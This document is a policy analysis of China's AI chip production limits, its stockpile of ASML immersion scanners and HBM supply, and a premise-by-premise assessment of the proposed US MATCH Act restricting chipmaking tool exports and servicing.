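SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Finished AI chips follow wafer starts by about five months. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

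If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, its computing output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. By then, Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Measured by memory bandwidth, which limits some AI work more than computing speed does, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

### The stock of immersion scanners

The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that puts China's stock of DUV machines at 340 or more and implies that it has more than doubled since late 2023. The figure probably comes from a count published in September 2026 by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. A former US export control official and a former White House technology adviser wrote it. They know the subject well, but they also want a ban on all sales of immersion scanners to China.

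CTS counted 343 ASML immersion scanners that Chinese-owned fabs imported between 2012 and early 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. About 270 are from the NXT:1980i family, 28 are more advanced, and 45 are older. Lianhe Zaobao lists the 28 more advanced machines as the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, while Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines.

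The count leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's, and doesn't subtract scanners that fabs have retired or resold. Other counts cover different machines and periods:

- AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024.
- Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, uses Chinese customs data for roughly the five years to 2023. That total probably includes dry scanners and purchases by foreign-owned fabs.
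- IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number of DUV machines now running in Chinese fabs at more than 300.

CTS estimates that Chinese-owned fabs bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. Subtracting these purchases leaves at most 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, which fits the claim that the stock has more than doubled. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so Chinese fabs would have bought about 70% of them. Tom's Hardware points out that these numbers are consistent with ASML's accounts but can't be confirmed from them.

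#### Purchases by year

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. It then fell to 33% in 2025, 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. ASML says the 2024 peak partly reflected a backlog of earlier orders. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough scanners for three years of expansion, so the fall since 2024 doesn't mean that Chinese fabs are short of them.

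China also rushed to buy other tools. It imported $27.4 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, 46% more than in 2022, according to Hsiao. Tech and Business' *Senate Bill Would Ban US Exports of DUV Chipmaking Equipment to China*, citing NBC News, puts imports at $10.7 billion in 2016 and about $51.1 billion in 2025, though the two sources may not count the same equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from the main toolmakers and found that the share of each company's worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

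#### What the scanners could make

Making AI chips takes only a small part of this stock. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 910C-equivalent chips a year if the fab has enough of the other tools. At that rate, 15 scanners could support Huawei's entire 2026 output.

The American Enterprise Institute calculates that the scanners China bought in 2024 alone could process several million 7 nm-class wafers if each ran at full speed all year. Making a million Ascend 950s takes about 36,000 wafers at a 40% yield.

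These are estimates of what the scanners could produce, but most of the scanners print memory and older logic chips, including 28 nm chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm supply. SMIC would also need more etching, deposition and inspection machines to use many more scanners for 7 nm chips.

### What Chinese toolmakers can make

Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* gives the share as 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, when it reached 31% in dry etching and 27% in deposition.

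These shares don't show how good the machines are or which tools fabs can't buy from Chinese suppliers. A Chinese etcher in a 28 nm fab counts as much as one that replaces an American machine on a 7 nm line. The Georgetown research centre CSET notes gains in some tools but says lithography "remains the critical chokepoint". Materials are also a problem. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

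#### Immersion scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. Its anonymous sources expected about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong as the first customers. Reuters, citing a single source, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna.

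SMIC has been testing a scanner from a related company, Yuliangsheng, since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Most parts of the new machines are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have held back production.

The new scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. But Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has disclosed its speed or overlay, both of which matter for multipatterning. Analysts quoted by CNA say that earlier reports of Chinese immersion scanners proved false, and that building a machine is much easier than keeping it running all year in a fab.

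Five scanners would be less than 4% of what ASML sells in a year, so they can't replace imports across China's chip industry. But a small number could matter for AI chips, where the scanners' quality is more important than their quantity. CTS's estimate implies that 25 Chinese scanners could support 2.5 million 910C-equivalents a year if they performed as well as the NXT:1980i.

#### EUV prototypes

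Chinese engineers have built an EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older ASML machines, according to reports TrendForce covered in December 2025. The prototype hasn't made any chips, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China more than 20 years behind ASML. ASML took about 15 years to get from that stage to machines used for volume production. China could be faster, because its engineers know which approach works and can study ASML's machines. Epoch AI expects no useful Chinese EUV machine before 2030.

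### What would have happened without the controls

Several restrictions have held back Chinese AI chips at once, so Huawei's small output doesn't measure the effect of the tool controls alone. The Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV scanner to China in 2019, and US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in late 2020, both before BIS introduced its controls on chipmaking tools and HBM.

Without US export controls, Huawei would probably still be buying its chips from TSMC. It was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer for its first EUV process. China would then have far more AI chips, but SMIC would lack its most important reason to develop advanced processes.

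If the tool controls alone had not existed, SMIC could have bought EUV scanners and the best American equipment, but it might still have been years behind TSMC. TSMC began mass-producing 16 nm chips in 2015, and SMIC reached the equivalent in 2019. The gap at 7 nm was also about four years, from 2018 to 2022. SMIC's N+3 process matched the density of TSMC's N6 about five years after TSMC introduced it. On density alone, SMIC is only slightly further behind than it was before the controls.

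This suggests experience explains much of the gap so far. But the lag could soon grow. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process from 2020. Epoch AI expects N+4 to reach the Ascend line in late 2028, a lag of about eight years. David Dai of Bernstein is more pessimistic and says Chinese chipmakers are "not able to shrink any more" with their current tools.

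China's drive to make its own chipmaking tools began before the US controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that an earlier national science plan had identified lithography as a strategic technology. The Made in China 2025 plan set targets of a domestic immersion scanner before 2025 and a domestic EUV machine before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China missed the immersion target. The controls may have given Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

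#### Which limit is tightest

Money is probably not the main limit on Chinese fabs' production. They spent more than $13 billion on one family of scanners in two years, and even at low yields the processor dies account for a small part of an Ascend chip's price.

Manufacturing skill matters more, and yields usually improve as a fab gains experience. SMIC has had N+3 in production for only about a year. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. If Hua Hong can make the processes work, China's output will depend less on a single company.

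Fairly strong evidence points to HBM as the tightest limit in 2026. Half of Huawei's planned output this year is the 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Huawei would have less reason to make so many if it had enough HBM for all its good processor dies. However, the 950PR also suits AI work that needs less bandwidth, and Nvidia sells a chip with similar specifications.

The controls contributed to the shortage of HBM, because BIS restricts both HBM and the tools for making it. Chinese companies bought millions of stacks in the last months before the ban, so they would almost certainly have kept buying without it. CXMT couldn't replace those imports immediately because it lacked experience.

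CXMT's expansion should make it easier to tell in 2027 what limits Huawei's output. If output rises in step with the supply of Chinese HBM, memory was the limit. If HBM becomes plentiful and output stays flat, the tighter limit is probably SMIC's yields, its other tools or China's packaging capacity.

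## The dispute over tighter controls, premise by premise

Congress is close to tightening the controls by law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would end sales of immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs, whatever chips they make. It would cut off several named Chinese companies from most foreign chipmaking equipment and restrict the servicing of machines they already have. If allied governments did not adopt the same controls by a deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' exports.

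The current controls are mostly BIS regulations, which any administration can loosen. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that a statute would take that choice away from future presidents.

### What the bill would change

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, leads the Senate version, whose co-sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has four steps:

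1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and fabs that the controls will cover.
2. They press allied governments, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt the same controls.
3. Within 150 days, Commerce applies the controls to American equipment, and both departments report on whether each ally has matched them. They can extend the allies' deadline once, by up to 90 days.
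4. If diplomacy with an ally has failed, Commerce claims jurisdiction over that country's equipment and applies the controls itself.

The equipment list includes all immersion scanners, machines for making through-silicon vias, cobalt deposition machines, and everything that already needs a licence for all of China. It also includes the rest of 3B993, unless the departments find that China can make an equivalent.

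That exemption is hard to get. A Chinese tool counts as equivalent only if advanced chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's tool. Chinese companies must also make enough of these tools to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern. Chinese-owned fabs have been importing about 90 immersion scanners a year, so China would have to make nearly 70 a year. BIS applied a looser standard in 2015, when it relaxed the etch control because one Chinese company made comparable machines.

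For most of this equipment, the ban applies across China, except at existing fabs that remain foreign-owned. Samsung's plant in Xi'an could keep buying the equipment, but a new Korean plant in China couldn't.

The bill would apply stricter rules to Chinese-owned advanced-node fabs, Chinese toolmakers, and every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. These buyers would lose access to anything the United States can bring under the EAR. Under the bill's definition, this includes foreign products containing a chip that was presumably made with American equipment, which would write the logic of Red Flag 26 into law. A Dutch vacuum pump with a controller chip would probably be covered, even if it were for a 28 nm line.

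The Senate text also covers any company with a joint venture or collaboration agreement with one of these firms, and this clause has no geographical limit. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, has Hua Hong make some of its chips. Read literally, the clause could therefore restrict exports to STMicroelectronics' own fabs in France and Italy, which Congress presumably doesn't intend.

#### Three versions

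The House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is similar to the Senate bill. In June, Baumgartner offered a milder version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as a House amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
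| Immersion scanners | All | All | All |
| Rest of 3B993 | Covered unless exempted | Covered unless exempted | Not automatically covered |
| Companies named or identified by reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Licences to export | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Required, with no clear policy |
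| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The two April bills differ in what happens when an ally misses the deadline, though ChinaTalk describes them as identical in substance. Under the House bill, US controls take effect automatically unless the departments certify that every ally has complied. Under the Senate bill, they take effect only if the departments certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine US security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could decline to certify that.

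The final text may be closer to the June amendment. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that by 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act in the defence bill. Negotiators made few changes, she says, but softened the servicing provisions, so that toolmakers will need US permission instead of facing an outright ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an earlier amendment had dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures.

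Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law. But twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel from this year's bill, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. On 5 December, the trade publication Defense Daily described support for the bill as tenuous.

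If the president signed the bill on 20 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August. At the recent rate of imports, Chinese-owned fabs could buy about 37 more immersion scanners in 150 days or 59 in 240, unless the Dutch government refused the licences.

### The case for denial

The argument for the bill has five premises:

1. Chinese companies need these tools to make advanced AI chips.
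2. A few companies in allied countries supply the tools, so those countries can withhold them.
3. Withholding the tools would hold down China's output.
4. Chinese substitutes will come too late to matter.
5. The gain in security outweighs the cost.

The first premise has the best support. The third is weak in the short term unless the bill also limits servicing, and the fifth depends on how much one values a few years' lead in AI.

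### Premise 1: Chinese companies need these tools

Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), argues for a ban in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. He says that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power is the easiest of the three for governments to control. Lithography is the part of chipmaking that is hardest for China to replace. SMIC's 7 nm lines run on immersion scanners, and it has no EUV machines.

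Critics mostly accept this and object to the scope of the ban. By CTS's own estimate, Huawei's AI chips need only about 15 of China's more than 300 immersion scanners, and most of the rest make memory and older chips. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, confirms that the sponsors want the ban to cover tools for older chips too.

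Supporters of tighter controls argue that controls based on the buyer are easy to evade. Lawmakers say Chinese companies can acquire equipment for an older fab and later move it to a more advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). There seems to be no public count of machines moved this way, but the risk is real because ASML's NXT:1980i scanners can be used to make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips.

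A narrower rule could allow sales to 28 nm fabs that accept regular inspections. This would require Chinese cooperation and inspectors who could tell which wafers a scanner had printed. A total ban would require neither, but it would also block sales that pose no risk.

### Premise 2: Allied countries can withhold them

ASML and Nikon are the only established suppliers of immersion scanners, so the Dutch and Japanese governments could stop almost all sales. The premise is weaker for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges that Chinese machines are already at or near the standard advanced chips require, though they may be slower and Chinese companies might struggle to make enough of them.

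The governments concerned object to Washington making the decision for them. The Dutch foreign ministry called cross-border measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten said on 4 December that his cabinet had written to Congress, and called the bill unwise and unnecessary given existing rules. Trade minister Sjoerdsma has told parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far", according to Quell.

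Other European governments have supported the Dutch. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls have "no leakage", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. A US congressional committee found that ASML sold 70% of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). Both claims can be true, because Šefčovič means that European companies follow their governments' rules, while the committee thinks the rules allow too much.

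The sponsors also appeal to fairness. American toolmakers generally can't service machines at advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of income for some allied companies. A common rule would stop foreign rivals from taking American toolmakers' customers, but it would also end many of the American companies' own remaining sales, and Applied Materials depends more on China than ASML does.

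#### Whether Washington can force the issue

The United States tried something similar in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would fare better than the 1982 US sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline. Washington has been negotiating over chip tools for years, and the Dutch and Japanese have tolerated US rules on foreign-made goods when those rules stop smuggling through third countries. European leaders in 1982 also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas losing tool sales to China mainly threatens particular companies.

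Washington also has more practical leverage this time. ASML's scanners use light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in California, and ASML couldn't quickly replace them. The bill lets Commerce restrict how foreign toolmakers use such essential American parts.

But American chipmakers can't replace ASML either. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Jetten wouldn't say whether he would use ASML's position as leverage, and that he ruled nothing out. Withholding EUV machines would hurt ASML more than the bill would, so his refusal to rule it out is probably a bargaining position. The Dutch are more likely to adopt their own controls, since the bill lets Commerce lift the American ones from any country whose rules have the same practical effect.

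White House officials told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration hadn't wanted it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Ricketts said he wouldn't soften the bill to protect European industry. Japanese officials and toolmakers left their own meetings in Congress with the impression that the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions.

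### Premise 3: Denial would hold down output

Analysts at the broker Bernstein said the bill could freeze China's capacity to make advanced chips at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Brown estimates that China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing scanners at the present rate.

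If China imported 90 scanners a year for ten years, it would add 900. CTS estimates that one scanner can support at least 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. If a third of the new scanners made AI chips, they could support about 30 million a year, with roughly the combined computing power of Nvidia's entire 2026 output. Parity is therefore possible, but China would also need enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), other tools and working dies in time, and Nvidia will be making far more by then.

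A sales ban would probably have little short-term effect, because Huawei seems to be short of HBM rather than scanners. A ban could slow the expansion of memory production, because CXMT needs immersion scanners to make DRAM. But CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough scanners for three years, so a ban passed now might have little visible effect on AI chips until about 2029.

Supporters want to limit servicing partly for this reason. It is the main provision that could affect scanners China already has.

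### Servicing the machines already in China

The bill defines servicing broadly. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even advice on good maintenance practice.

Fabs need this help constantly. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' sites to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. In a DUV scanner, for example, the laser makes light by sending electrical pulses through a gas. The gas degrades and the electrodes wear away, so engineers have to replace both regularly.

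Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would be inoperable within a year without outside help. IO+ reported an estimate of a slower decline, with yields beginning to fall after 12 to 18 months. Neither estimate comes with published data, and no country has yet lost ASML's support for a large number of modern scanners.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and subcontractors there do some of the work. If the foreign companies left, these engineers could work for the fabs, probably for more money.

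Slower repairs alone wouldn't reduce output much. A scanner that runs 97% of the time is idle for about 11 days a year. If every repair took three times as long, it would be idle for 33 days and its output would fall by about 6%.

#### Spare parts

Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply the lasers for ASML's DUV scanners. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether the bill would stop these suppliers from delivering to Chinese fabs. The Senate text seems to cover them, because a laser with a controller chip is an item the United States could bring under the EAR, and the bill would prohibit exports of such items to the named companies. The uncertainty is more about enforcement than about whether the bill covers these suppliers.

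Chinese fabs would have other sources of parts. RSLaser, a company in Beijing, makes lasers of this type, and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of parts whose designs have leaked. Fabs could also strip some scanners to repair others. If they stripped two out of every three, more than 100 would remain, several times the number needed to make Huawei's AI chips. This works less well for parts that wear out, such as laser electrodes, because those in the stripped machines are worn too.

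Calibration might be the bigger problem for AI chips. A scanner that has drifted out of calibration may still be good enough for 28 nm chips but ruin 7 nm ones, which depend on multipatterning. Poor servicing would therefore probably harm advanced production first. SMIC could respond by assigning its best engineers and newest scanners to its advanced production lines.

#### Taking the machines apart

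Critics also warn that a servicing ban would help China copy the scanners. Lithos Graphein, the lithography veteran, expects abandoned machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the company building China's own immersion scanners, according to the Hindustan Times. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study the data stored in them.

Chinese engineers can already do some of this. They have reportedly reverse-engineered older ASML machines, and Chinese fabs own hundreds of scanners. A ban would lower the cost of dismantling one. A working immersion scanner is worth tens of millions of dollars, and taking it apart means losing production, but a scanner that no one can repair is worth more as a source of information. Former ASML employees might be an even better source, because a dismantled lens doesn't show how its maker polished and aligned it.

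Copying would still take years, and the sponsors think China will try it whatever Congress does. But the argument is a good reason to avoid a sudden and complete ban, which would make many scanners useless to their owners at the same time.

The softened version of the bill partly meets this objection. Under it, BIS could license servicing at a 28 nm plant and refuse it at SMIC's advanced lines. Fabs would then have a reason to keep their machines intact, and Washington could threaten to withdraw the licences later. ASML's engineers would also still see how customers use the scanners. The result depends on how BIS reviews applications. The April bills' policy of denial would have ruled out this approach for the named companies.

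### Premise 4: Substitutes will come too late

The sponsors and ASML make opposite predictions about Chinese competition. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says restrictions would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. Chinese academics quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, also say restrictions make China stronger. IO+ reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsors the bill, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

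All of them have an interest in being believed. ASML wants to keep its sales, and Beijing would have less reason to oppose the bill if it expected to benefit. Moolenaar is right that China wanted its own scanners before the controls existed, but Dassen's argument doesn't depend on China having a new motive. Chinese fabs have been buying about 90 foreign immersion scanners a year because they are better than any made in China. A ban would give Aishengna those customers, along with the production experience it needs to improve.

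A ban could speed up Chinese toolmakers and still leave China with fewer scanners for several years. The table illustrates this with assumptions that favour ASML's argument. In the ban scenario, Chinese production starts from the reported plan for about 20 immersion scanners in 2027 and doubles every year. In the scenario without a ban, Chinese production is half as large in each year and imports continue at 90 a year.

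| Year | New scanners without a ban | New scanners with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 20 |
| 2028 | 110 | 40 |
| 2029 | 130 | 80 |
| 2030 | 170 | 160 |
| Total | 510 | 300 |

Even in this case, China would have 210 fewer new scanners by the end of 2030 with the ban than without it. The assumptions are generous, because 160 scanners would be more than ASML sold worldwide in 2025, and they include Chinese machines being equally good. But if production kept doubling, China would add more scanners each year with the ban than without it from 2031.

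So a ban probably gains time, perhaps four years or more, but leads to a stronger Chinese competitor afterwards. Brown accepts a version of this tradeoff. He wants to preserve the American advantage into the 2030s so that the United States has more time to deal with the effects of very powerful AI. Someone who expects AI to matter most in the next five years has a good reason to agree with him, but a temporary advantage is much less valuable to someone who expects the contest to last decades.

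The argument is weaker for etching and deposition machines, because Chinese toolmakers already sell many of these and could win the remaining customers sooner.

### Premise 5: The security gain outweighs the cost

Supporters think the gain is very large. Ricketts calls China the greatest threat to Western civilisation and says the West has to stop arming it. ChinaTalk's hosts put China's stock of Chinese-designed AI chips at about 1 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, compared with more than 30 million in the United States. Chinese companies could use almost a million more through data centres in Southeast Asia, which the MATCH Act doesn't affect.

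BIS has never published an estimate of how much military power a given number of chips would add, so this gain is hard to compare with the costs. The costs are easier to estimate, at least those borne by toolmakers.

#### What the toolmakers would lose

ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, with about 20%, or €9 billion, from China, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie*. Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) gives China's share in 2025 as 29.1%. Some reports give 33% for that year, which seems to count machines but not servicing. IO+ estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing revenue is at risk.

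The €9 billion is an upper limit. Foreign-owned fabs in China could keep buying, as could some unlisted Chinese companies that want dry scanners. ASML also said in October that its planned output wouldn't meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*. It could therefore sell some of the machines meant for China to other customers. Much of the shortage is probably in EUV machines, and ASML can't convert immersion scanners into those, but advanced fabs need both kinds. The loss would hurt ASML more once the AI boom slows.

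The Hindustan Times argues that Chinese sales also pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. If ASML keeps about half of its revenue after production costs, €9 billion of sales contributes around €4.5 billion, slightly more than the €4.3 billion it spent on research in 2024. ASML could protect its research budget by paying less to shareholders, at least for a while, so the lost sales wouldn't necessarily slow its progress.

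The industry as a whole has more at stake than ASML's figures suggest. The five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue, according to AFP. Suppliers would suffer too, including the German companies Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, and Trumpf, which makes lasers. Some of these sales would continue, because unlisted buyers could still buy many ordinary tools under the bill.

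#### Older chips and memory

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The Hindustan Times argues that without new DUV machines China couldn't expand this production, so supplies would tighten. Supplies of older memory chips would also tighten, at a time when buyers are counting on new Chinese production to lower prices.

A sales ban would only stop capacity from growing, because existing fabs could keep running. The rules on named companies could do more damage, because the 28 nm plants of SMIC and Hua Hong, China's largest foundries, would lose foreign parts and perhaps servicing as well as new machines. If that shut down a tenth of China's 28 nm capacity, world 28 nm supply would fall by nearly 7%.

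Some supporters would probably see less dependence on Chinese chips as a benefit. Other countries could build 28 nm fabs, but that takes two or three years, and carmakers would pay more in the meantime. The June amendment limits this problem by leaving out Hua Hong's older fabs, although SMIC's would still be covered.

#### Chinese retaliation

China could respond by restricting exports of minerals that Western industries need. It did this with rare earths in 2025, and Washington then withdrew its restrictions on chip-design software and suspended the Affiliates Rule. That is strong evidence that China is willing to retaliate and that retaliation can work.

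China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML had a contract to maintain SMIC's scanners and the United States refused a licence, China could penalise ASML, which has offices and staff there, for stopping work. If ASML continued, it could face American fines or lose access to American parts.

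Supporters have two replies. Brown thinks a gradual, long-term restriction is less likely to provoke China than a sudden one. ChinaTalk adds that if Congress passes a law, the president can tell Beijing that he has no power to reverse it. China would then gain less by retaliating.

ChinaTalk compares this to the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, through which Congress limited trade with the Soviet Union against the president's wishes, and says the reaction was minimal. That is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 over the new conditions. A president who can't make concessions also has fewer ways to end a dispute.

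The Netherlands may be less exposed to Chinese retaliation than the United States. After his own talks, Sjoerdsma said he saw no sign of retaliation against the Dutch, because Beijing regards the bill as an American matter, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing on 25 November and issued a joint declaration with his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, supporting further consultations on export controls. Beijing might be more likely to retaliate if the Netherlands adopted the ban itself to avoid American jurisdiction.

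#### Selling chips while blocking tools

Sjoerdsma also accuses Washington of inconsistency for letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to China while asking allies to give up tool sales. The Trump administration has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 matches the H100 in computing performance and has more memory.

The charge has some force. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. If these were all H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 96,000 of them. Huawei, China's main domestic producer, planned to make an average of about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter that year. The American sales would then have given China more than 40% as much computing power as Huawei's planned output for a quarter.

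There is a coherent argument for selling chips and withholding tools. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a scanner helps produce new chips for many years. Selling chips may also reduce demand for Huawei's. But this argument fits poorly with the sponsors' warnings about the Chinese military, which could use an imported chip as easily as a domestic one.

Congress is trying to narrow the gap through the AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package. The bill would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 in China. Eastland's account suggests the bill would still let the administration license H200s, so a future president could resume those sales while ASML remained shut out.
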